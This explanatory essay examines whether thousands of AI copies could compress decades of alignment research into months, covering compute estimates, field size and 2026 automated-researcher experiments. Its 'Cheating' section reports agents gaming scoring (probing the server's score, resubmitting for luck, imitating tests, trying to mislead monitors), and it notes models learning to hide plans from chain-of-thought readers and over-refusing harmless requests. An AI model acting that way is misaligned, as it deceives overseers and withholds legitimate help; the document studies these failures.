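# How Much Alignment Research Could Thousands of AI Researchers Do in a Few Months?

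## The plan to use AI for alignment research, and why time is short

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to detect when they pursue something else. The problem arises because developers train modern AI models instead of writing their behaviour line by line. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it scores well on a very large collection of tasks. The model may have learnt what its developers wanted, or some other habit that earns the same score. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent one of the standard training methods and now leads the Alignment Research Center, argued in lectures in November 2026 that present methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, he said, the models sometimes learn to cheat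 more cleverly.

A typical alignment project might build a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. A researcher collects several thousand conversations, some about making weapons and some harmless, and records the model's internal activity during each one. She then trains the probe to separate the two groups and tests it on new conversations, including some that people have deliberately disguised. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, has described using probes to shut down dangerous conversations as fairly standard practice.

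Another project might concern the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers read this text, or have a second model read it, to catch bad behaviour early. If they also punish the model for what they find there, it may learn to leave its plans out of the text. To measure the effect, a researcher trains one version of the model with the punishment and one without it, then counts how often each version cheats and how often the reader notices. This experiment needs two training runs, while the probe needs little more than an existing model and some data, and that difference matters a great deal for how fast AI systems could do this work.

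### Copies, and the two uses of compute

Training a model produces a file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the file can load it onto one set of chips or a thousand, and each set then runs a separate copy of the model. The copies have the same skills and blind spots because they share the same weights, but each works on its own task. Each new human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, whereas a developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its spare chips allow. Christiano thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and outperform the best of them at almost everything.

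Automated research uses compute (chips and time on chips) in two ways. Each copy of the AI uses compute to read, reason and write code, and its experiments use more compute to train and test models. The compute used for experiments is called experiment compute, and it comes from the same supply. Suppose a developer sets aside 10,000 chips for alignment research and each copy occupies one chip. Running 9,000 copies leaves 1,000 chips for experiments, or about a ninth of a chip per copy. Running 1,000 copies leaves nine chips per copy, but there are far fewer copies to come up with ideas worth testing.

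### The proposal and its supporters

OpenAI set out the plan to use AI for alignment research in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that today's alignment methods depend on human supervision and so will not scale to superintelligence, because people will not be able to check the work of systems much more capable than themselves. The team would therefore try to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of compute, and let it carry the work forward in stages. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to steer AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had already secured. Half a dozen people familiar with the team later told Fortune (2024) that it never received that share.

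Leike explained the order of the steps that month on the AI risk podcast AXRP, in the episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team first has to work out how to make a researcher of this kind that it can trust, and then it uses that researcher on the rest of the problem. People align a model that they can still check, that model helps align a somewhat more capable successor, and the process repeats, so nobody has to align a superintelligence directly. Leike has called aligning the next model in a series substantially easier than aligning a system vastly smarter than its makers.

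AI companies kept the idea after the Superalignment team ended. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking in technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, told 80,000 Hours that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing part in safety work. In 2026, Anthropic ran experiments with teams of what it calls automated alignment researchers.

The plan's weak point is trust. A misaligned automated researcher could do its alignment work badly on purpose, and the flaws would pass into the next model. Cotra argued that checking everything the AI systems produce holds up progress, but if people stop checking before they have good reason to rely on the results, they give the systems the power to take over. The plan therefore works only with models that are capable enough to do useful research, and either weak enough or well enough understood that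 people can safely use what they produce.

### How long the window might last

The window is the calendar time between the first AI systems able to do most alignment research and the first systems too dangerous to rely on. Much of the argument about the plan depends on how long the window is.

Cotra's account begins when AI systems have fully or almost fully automated AI research at the leading company. The AI progress once expected over the next 10, 20 or 30 years might then happen in a year or two, or even six months. The systems might not be very dangerous at first, but development could lead very quickly to systems with what she called "godlike abilities". She spoke of 6, 12 or 18 months of warning, and would use that time to redirect AI labour from further AI research to protective work.

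These round numbers come from a conversation, not a model, but they imply a range of speeds. Ten years of progress in two years is a speed-up of 5 times, 30 years in one year is 30 times, and 10 to 30 years in six months is 20 to 60 times. These figures describe progress in AI as a whole, most of which makes systems more capable, and alignment research might not speed up by the same factor. If it did, people would face the systems of 2050 with the alignment methods of 2050. If alignment research sped up only 3 times while everything else sped up 30 times, they would face the same systems with methods only a few years better than today's. Even if both sped up equally, alignment would be no further ahead of capabilities than it would have been without AI help, and the same difficulty would arrive sooner.

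Many people expect much slower change. The mainstream economic view, as Cotra presented it, rests on the past 100 to 150 years, when electricity, television and computers all arrived while growth in the richest economies stayed near 2% a year. People who hold this view have heard predictions of a sudden take-off before, and they expect unforeseen obstacles to slow this one too. Cotra accepts that there will be obstacles. She thinks the ones people name may lower the peak rate of growth, but that none of them is a reason for progress to stay at its present pace. If the slower view is right, the window could last many years and human researchers could do much of the work themselves. In the same interview, Cotra thought that AI systems able to beat the best human experts at any task done on a computer would probably come in the early 2030s.

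### Signs of acceleration in late 2026

By the end of 2026 there was direct evidence from inside one company that AI was speeding up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores and training data records, and interviewing its staff. Luisa Rodriguez recounted the findings in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

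The finding surprised some experts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An earlier METR trial, which randomly assigned software developers to work with or without AI tools, had found that the tools slowed them down. In the newer investigation, METR also found no bottleneck that would keep the acceleration from continuing. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence for the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders cannot examine the part of the investigation that bears most directly on how far the speed-up could go.

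Anthropic's own filings support the same conclusion, more cautiously. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out the precautions it intends to take as its models improve, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Roughly, the company crosses it when AI assistance doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic amended its S-1, the prospectus a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public, to warn that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Eight days later it amended the S-1 again to say it had determined that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new wording, which bases this determination on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. The day before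 this second amendment, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, and that this judgement was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

Cotra, who by then worked at METR, read her colleagues' report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the line. On the simplest reading of METR's numbers, Anthropic is close enough to the line that small choices about measurement decide which side it falls on. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress in a doubling, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

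A doubling is far below the speed-ups of 5 to 60 times in Cotra's account. It is also weak evidence about alignment research, since METR measured gains in capability. The evidence supports the claim that AI has begun to speed up AI research at one leading company, but it does not show that AI systems can yet do most alignment research, which is the point at which the window opens. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that, in its filing of 2 November, Anthropic said it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. The company also warned that AI assistance could speed up model development faster than the company could develop and test safety measures, and it admitted that it had not always recognised past accelerations straight away. People may therefore not learn that the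 window has opened until some time afterwards.

Christiano expects much faster gains within the next year or two, and thinks developers should probably slow down now. Developers and governments partly control how long the window lasts. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces his post. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month window. Such a delay adds time for alignment research only as long as other developers do not use it to pull ahead.

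A copy of an AI model that works day and night for six months puts in about 4,400 hours, a little over two years of full-time work for a person. A thousand copies would supply about 2,200 researcher-years (a researcher-year is one year of work by a full-time human researcher), or ten times as many if each copy thought ten times as fast as a person. But copies of one model may all have the same idea, their experiments have to wait for chips and then for training runs to finish, and somebody has to decide whether the results are right. The question is whether the copies could do decades of alignment research in a few months and, if not, which of these limits would prevent it.

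## What "decades of research" could mean

A thousand copies working for six months supply about 2,200 researcher-years of effort, but that figure doesn't measure what the effort achieves. AI systems "doing decades of alignment research in a few months" could mean any of three quantities, which can differ by factors of thousands.

Researcher-years count labour. A developer gets more of them by running more copies, or faster ones.

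Serial time is the amount of thinking one copy can do in sequence, where each step uses the result of the step before. If a full-time working year is 2,000 hours, a copy that thinks five times as fast as a person and never stops does about 22 working years of thinking in a calendar year. Adding more copies does not change that number.

A field-year is the progress that everyone now working on alignment makes together in a calendar year. It can't be measured directly, so anyone who uses the unit has to judge how long today's field would have needed to reach the same results. "Decades of research" sounds like a claim about field-years, but one can calculate only labour and serial time from the number and speed of the chips.

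### Labour, thinking time and progress

Suppose a developer gives a million copies the same question, such as how to stop a model from leaving its plans out of its chain of thought, and lets each copy work on it for a day at human speed. Together they put in 24 million hours, or 12,000 researcher-years. If they all try the same idea first, the developer gets a million attempts at one idea. Comparing the attempts and keeping the best has some value, but it would be misleading to call the result 12,000 years of research. Each copy has also had only 24 hours, so none has got much further than a person could in three working days.

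Suppose a single copy thinks 50 times as fast as a person and does the experiment on punishing a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, which needs two training runs. A person might take a day to write the code, wait two weeks for the runs to finish side by side, and take another day to study the results, for a total of 16 days. The copy could write the code and study the results in ten minutes each, but it would still need a little more than 14 days, which is about an eighth less time. During the two weeks of training, it could do more than eight working years of thinking. It could use that time to plan its next experiments, but it wouldn't know which plans the results would make pointless.

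For a mathematical problem that needs no experiments, the speed of each copy matters much more than the number of copies. Imagine a proof that would take one person ten years, or 20,000 working hours, because each step depends on the last. Ten thousand copies at human speed could put in 20,000 hours of labour in two hours, but they could not divide the steps among themselves. One copy at 50 times human speed could work through all the steps in 17 days.

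### Finnveden's estimate

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at Open Philanthropy, attempted a well-specified calculation of how much labour a developer could get from a short lead over its rivals. He imagined a cautious group of developers that advances as fast as its competitors until its models are about to become dangerous, then stops making them more capable and puts all its effort into alignment research. If its rivals are X months behind, the group has X months to work before they catch up. Finnveden wanted to know how much research the group could do in each of those months.

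Finnveden began with the chips that trained the model, since the developer can use them to run copies once training ends. He supposed that the developer had used a quarter of the world's AI chips of early 2023 for a year. Those chips could do about 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second, and he assumed they would do useful work half the time. Under the scaling rules of the time, the resulting model would have about 11 trillion weights, or parameters. Language models read and write text in tokens, or word pieces, which average about three quarters of a word. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the chips could produce about 23 million tokens a second, which he rounded to 20 million. A companion post, *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, gives 20 million as a rough minimum. It also says that language models of the time wrote 10 to 100 tokens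 a second, and Finnveden used 50.

He then converted tokens into human work by assuming that 100 tokens achieve as much as one second of a human researcher's time, and that ten streams working in parallel write ten of those tokens each. At 50 tokens a second, this takes a fifth of a second, so a group of ten streams does five seconds' worth of human research every second. Chips can run all day, while a person works about eight hours in 24, which adds another factor of three. Each group therefore does 15 months of a researcher's work in every calendar month.

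Finnveden divided the 23 million tokens a second by 100 to get 230,000 researcher-seconds of work per second, then divided that by 15 to get about 15,000 groups. He concluded that each month of lead would be worth 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months.

The number of researchers is too low by a factor of three. The 230,000 is the rate of work while the chips are running, with no adjustment for the human working day, but the 15 already includes that adjustment. Finnveden should have divided by five, which gives 46,000 researchers. Counting streams gives the same number. At 50 tokens a second per stream, 23 million tokens a second is 460,000 streams, or 46,000 groups of ten. With only 15,000 groups, two thirds of the streams would be idle. His intermediate figure of about 600 billion researcher-seconds a month also gives 46,000. Someone working eight hours a day works 864,000 seconds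 in 30 days, so 600 billion seconds is about 690,000 researcher-months, or 46,000 researchers working for 15 months.

Finnveden assumes a month of work with no weekends or holidays. With a working year of 2,000 hours, the corrected total is about 83,000 researcher-years for each month of lead, compared with his published figure of 27,000. He also considered a larger case, in which a developer trains a model on 1,000 times as much compute over four months instead of twelve. The developer could then run about 100 times as many copies, which he put at 1.5 million researchers. The same correction raises this to 4.6 million.

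Total labour is N ÷ k, where N is the number of tokens produced each second and k is the number that match one researcher-second. It doesn't depend on the speed of each stream, because halving that speed doubles the number of streams the same output represents. Serial time does depend on stream speed, and on how Finnveden split the 100 tokens. If one stream had to write all 100 in order, it would need two seconds for each researcher-second, and would think at half human speed. There would then be 460,000 researchers, each doing a month and a half of work per month, and the total would still be 690,000 researcher-months.

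Finnveden wrote that he "more-or-less made up" the exchange rate. He also pointed out that AI systems will have a very different mix of talents from people, so no fixed number of tokens can match a researcher across every part of the job. He suggested that a better model might have AI systems taking over research tasks one at a time, with each task needing few resources once they can do it. If the work depends on human supervision, the number and speed of the supervisors could limit progress, however much computing power is available.

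### How many copies could run now

Better numbers now exist for both N and k. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that in the autumn of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, about 44% of its total. Epoch's researchers thought GPT-5 probably used 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, far fewer than Finnveden's 11 trillion, and that the chips did useful work only 5% to 30% of the time, against his 50%. On these assumptions the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from ChatGPT's message counts came to about 20 trillion. Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second, roughly ten times Finnveden's figure.

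Epoch AI estimated the exchange rate between tokens and human work in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, which seems to be around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. The second used software tasks that METR had timed with human programmers. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a working day. Finnveden's guess of 100 tokens a second comes to 2.9 million tokens for a working day. That is within the second range, so his guess has held up well, at least for the kind of programming task METR measures.

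At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day would do the work of 6.6 million people. Epoch AI's median estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available compute by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers on the same hardware. All these figures apply only to tasks that AI systems can already do, so they don't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. Research includes many tasks that 2025 models did badly or could not do at all.

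Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, up from the 1.1 million used in the earlier estimate. If the company still runs models on the same share of its chips, that increase alone would raise the estimate from 7 million workers to nearly 11 million.

How much text each copy has to keep in view matters more than that. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips, about 3.4 million of them at the end of 2025, could generate with a large open model called Kimi K2.6. With requests of 8,000 tokens, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With requests of 128,000 tokens, which are common when an AI agent works through a large body of code, they could generate only 500 million, or 40 times fewer. Research agents that read papers, logs and code are closer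 to the slow end. At the 128,000-token rate, a single chip supports about three streams at 50 tokens a second each. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the estimate treats each request as new, while an agent can keep some of what it has already read in the chip's memory.

Serial speed has barely changed since 2023. The same study put GPT-5.5 at about 30 to 35 tokens a second, Claude Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60. At 50 tokens a second, a copy writing its tokens in order takes 33 minutes to finish a one-hour task that needs 100,000 tokens, and more than five and a half hours if the task needs a million. A model can finish sooner by splitting its work into parallel streams, but Finnveden's fivefold advantage in thinking speed depends on a split that he assumed. The METR tasks suggest that a copy of GPT-5 working alone could be anywhere from about twice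 as fast as a person to about five times slower.

Forecasts of much faster copies rely on better software and hardware. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. It took 50 times human speed to be 500 words, or about 650 tokens, a second, which is more than ten times the speed at which companies served their best models in the spring of 2026. If the projection came true, the copies would produce about 18 million researcher-years of work in a month, and each copy would do about 18 working years of thinking.

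### How many people work on alignment now

Counts of the human AI safety field are rough. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) listed 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety research and estimated that they had about 600 full-time workers, a number growing 21% a year. McAleese guessed each organisation's headcount from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. A further 500 people worked on policy, governance and advocacy. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives a compatible total of more than a thousand people working full time on risks from advanced AI by 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017.

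The count of 600 is probably too low. One reader noticed that McAleese had revised his counts for past years upwards each time, as he found people who had already been working in the field. Based on those revisions, the reader suggested that the current figure might be an undercount of 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that some of the revisions came from including more organisations and changing his method. Another reader thought his figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were surprisingly small.

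Another count is also uncertain. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and websites for a Bloomberg columnist, whose article appears in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. It included temporary fellows and people working on security or on stopping chatbots from harming users' mental health. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figures too low, and none offered a better number. Anthropic said the count of 119 for its staff materially understated how many of them work on reducing risks.

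If technical research has kept growing at 21% a year, McAleese's figure of 600 would have grown to a little over 700 by late 2026, and correcting for an undercount of 50% to 100% gives roughly 1,100 to 1,450. Growth may also have sped up. LinkedIn said in October 2026 that employers' demand for AI safety roles had risen 91% in a year, according to Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, but that category includes policy and product work, and employers may not have filled all the roles. A round figure of 1,000 technical researchers is good enough here, because the number of copies is far more uncertain. A field-year is therefore about 1,000 researcher-years of labour.

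The growth also affects what "a decade of research" means. If the field keeps growing at 21% a year, it will put in about 33 times as much labour over the next ten years as it did this year. AI systems that did ten field-years of research in a few months would match a decade of work by a field that stopped growing in 2026. To match a field that kept growing at 21% a year until 2036, they would need to do about 33 field-years.

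### Labour compared

The table compares several estimates of AI labour with the field's. Each row uses Finnveden's 100 tokens per researcher-second, and the last column gives how long 1,000 people would take to work the same number of hours.

| Source of the tokens | Tokens a second | Researcher-years in a month | Years of work for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden's 2023 estimate, as published | 23 million | 27,000 | 27 |
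| The same estimate, corrected | 23 million | 83,000 | 83 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of all OpenAI's capacity for running models, 2025 | 220 million | 790,000 | 790 |
| 1% of that capacity | 2.2 million | 7,900 | 8 |
| 10,000 new Nvidia chips with 128,000-token requests, from Epoch AI's figures | 1.5 million | 5,300 | 5 |

In terms of labour alone, the claim about decades easily holds in Finnveden's scenario, where a developer uses all its training chips for alignment. A month would supply 83 years of the field's work, or 27 by his uncorrected figure. The claim is less secure if the developer gives alignment a small share of its chips. One per cent of OpenAI's 2025 capacity would supply eight years of the field's labour in a month and about 47 in six months. If a working day takes 8 million tokens, the top of the range from METR's tasks, six months would supply only 17 years.

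These shares are also expensive to set aside, because paying customers want the same chips. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold.

The last column of the table can be read as field-years of progress only if an hour of AI labour produces as much progress as an hour of the field's own labour. There are good reasons to expect less, since each extra worker usually adds less than the one before. In the corrected version of Finnveden's month, the copies would make ten field-years of progress if an hour of their work were worth, on average, about an eighth of an hour of the field's. If it were worth a hundredth, they would make about ten months of ordinary progress. With 1% of OpenAI's 2025 capacity for six months, the copies would have to be about 60% as productive as the field, hour for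 hour, to make three decades of progress.

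## What teams of automated alignment researchers have done

AI systems could supply decades of labour within months, but a count of hours doesn't measure how much progress they would make in each one. In 2026, two teams working with Anthropic and one led from Princeton University gave AI agents real research problems and compared their results with people's. The agents did better than people where a computer program could score every attempt, but failed on two questions that only an expert could judge.

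### Nine copies and one score

Anthropic made the first experiment public in April. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises the experiment, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the technical details in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising models more capable than themselves. In this experiment, a small model with about half a billion parameters stood in for the people, and a larger one with four billion stood in for the superhuman system. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The small model learnt the task from correct answers and then labelled new examples, making some mistakes. The large model learnt only from those labels.

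If the large model copies its teacher's mistakes, it ends up no better than the teacher. If it works out what the teacher was trying to convey, it can do nearly as well as a model that learnt from correct answers. The researchers measured this with a number called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) ÷ (C − W)

W is the teacher's accuracy, C is the large model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and S is its accuracy after training on the teacher's labels. For example, the teacher might get 60% right, while the large model gets 80% after training on correct answers and 65% after training on the teacher's labels. The PGR is then (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.25.

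Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of them scored 0.23. The team then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy could write code and train models in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The copies shared a forum for their findings and a store for their code, and a remote server scored their predictions. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the copies had a method that scored 0.97. Tokens and training cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour a copy worked.

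The two people did not have the same chance to succeed as the copies of Claude. If they worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of what the copies did. They were also tuning existing methods, while the copies could invent new ones and had the researchers' own code to build on. The two people did not get another 700 hours, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an hour of Claude's work was worth more or less than an hour of theirs. The gain in calendar time is clearer, since two people working eight-hour days would need ten working weeks to put in 800 hours.

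The score of 0.97 is probably too high, because the copies could submit predictions as often as they liked, and with enough attempts some methods score well by luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test data had in effect become part of the search, so they tried two of the methods on new subjects, changing only the settings. The best one scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It depended on the large model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

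Anthropic also tried the copies' work on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, using its normal training systems. The improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. If Wen and colleagues are right, nobody has reported testing the 0.97 method on a commercial model. They suspect that they used the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's own preferences. They also note that the copies tend to come up with ideas that exploit features of the particular models and data they started with.

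### Starting points and workflows

To keep the copies from all trying the same thing, Wen and colleagues gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, or changing how much weight each training example carried. A second team of nine copies got no directions and soon settled on a few similar approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. That team scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human result.

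Too much direction made the copies of Claude less effective. In early trials, the researchers made them follow fixed steps from idea to plan to code to full training run, and the copies did worse than with no workflow. The steps pushed them into full training runs before they had checked the assumption an idea depended on. Without the steps, they usually ran a small test first. Asking Claude for a long list of specific ideas in advance also gave much worse results. These lessons come from development runs, and the team did not confirm them at full scale.

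A later and larger test found no benefit from varied starting points. Researchers working with Anthropic ran teams of five copies on stopping models from complying with disguised harmful requests. Seven teams each started with five different human ideas, seven with one shared human idea, and seven with none. Starting with five ideas produced more variety at first, but the variety was gone after about 20 attempts, and the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead. The April experiment had only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of its result. The problems also differed. The later teams began by reading a survey of published methods, and on well-studied problems the most popular published approach may be good enough that little is lost when every copy adopts it.

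### Ten alignment failures

That later test was part of a larger study published in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), deception, power seeking, and obeying prompt injections (instructions hidden in a document the model is reading).

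For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five copies of Claude then worked in parallel until their scores levelled off or 48 hours had passed. Each copy chose a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, an Nvidia AI chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the copy posted the score and its code to a shared forum before starting again. The rules barred the copies from training the model on test questions, their own answers or the answers of any stronger model. Another copy of Claude read the code for each method and blocked any that broke the rules.

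The researchers scored each method on three to five public tests. For each test, they measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. They combined these shares using the geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 64% of the gap on two tests and 1% on a third has an ordinary average of 43%, but a geometric mean of 16%.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the copies had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the untrained model in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the replies.

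The researchers also published a version of the study on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's more modest title fits the results better. When a team worked against a single test for prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test, but closed only 2% on a second test and widened the gap on a third. Training also lowered scores for following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the study's check for lost ability because it could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

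One part of the study resembles the plan to have each model align its successor. The team asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix the same kinds of behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 optimized directly for the audit used to measure its success, while production training has to address many behaviours that the audit left out.

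### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose training methods. They averaged two and a half years in the field, and each had published on at least one of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. On all seven, the copies found a method that beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An hour of a copy's work cost about $4 in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

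The people could not run experiments. They only submitted a written plan, which the team carried out. The copies made about 150 scored attempts at each behaviour and learnt from each one. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to include some luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also concede that researchers at leading AI companies might have had stronger ideas.

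On deception, the size of the copies' lead depends heavily on which human result they are compared with. Anthropic's summary reports that the copies closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while six human researchers averaged 20%. It also reports that the copies' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, which would mean that one person's untested plan closed more than 60% of the gap. Both methods had the same central idea, which was to train the model to answer a question under pressure the way it does without pressure. The copies could refine that idea over many attempts, while the person had to guess the details in advance.

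Chen and colleagues also tested whether the copies did better starting from a human idea than from their own. Thirty searches began with a human proposal and 30 did not, and the two groups reached similar scores. This suggests that the copies need little help choosing a method once somebody has defined the problem and built the tests. Humans still chose the problem in every run.

### Cheating

The copies cheated in both Anthropic studies. In the April study, the worst cases involved the maths and coding tasks. One copy noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the large model to choose that answer. On the coding task, copies ran the programs against tests instead of predicting whether they would work. Some worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score from the server rose.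 The researchers disqualified these entries, but they had not foreseen any of the tricks, and the copies found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

The August team made cheating harder by having the copies submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, and by never showing them the test questions. Other Claude models read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the copies' chains of thought, and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, a copy had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a test, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor. Some cases fell into more than one category. The researchers excluded all 39, and none was the method they reported for any behaviour.

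The true rate could be higher, since the monitors may have missed some cases. Anthropic thinks they caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their copies were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### More hours, smaller gains

In the 48-hour runs, teams reached on average about 80% of their final score in the first 12 hours.

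Chen and colleagues also ran two longer searches, each with 12 copies working for a week to improve ten behaviours at once. One used a model with 32 billion parameters and the other a model with 72 billion, and each copy had eight H100 chips. The copies put in about 2,000 hours per search, or one researcher-year. A score of 20 could mean that a method closed a fifth of the gap on every behaviour. With the smaller model, the best score was 11 after two hours, 17 after a day, 18 after three days and 22 at the end. With the larger model, it rose from 4 after two hours to 20 after a day, and then to 39. Over the last 80 hours, the copies put in nearly half a researcher-year of work and submitted 112 more models, but none scored higher.

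The rules explain some of the slowdown. A model can look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, so the researchers rejected any model that became noticeably less willing to help. In the smaller run, 69 of the 73 rejected models broke this rule. The best rejected model scored 48 points, more than twice the winner's 22. The copies could easily make the model more cautious but struggled to make it safer without making it less useful. Chen and colleagues caution that the search simply stopped at 22, and a better method may exist.

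Even when scores rose, the models did not always become safer. For deception, the team ran Petri audits on methods from across the rankings, scoring bad behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The model scored 7.5 untrained, 5.4 with a method from the middle of the rankings, and 5.7 with the winning method. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The audits covered only eight methods across two behaviours, and the small models may already have been about as safe as they could get. If the pattern holds more widely, much of the work of raising a method from a middling score to the top adds little safety.

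### Two questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research with no numerical score to improve. It took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One asked how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other asked how a model for tabular data could detect that new data differ from its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer each question and write a paper good enough for the conference. It had six days, $3,000 for model use, chips for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

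Both reviewers recommended rejection, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper on personas, found the experiments "bizarre". The other reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.

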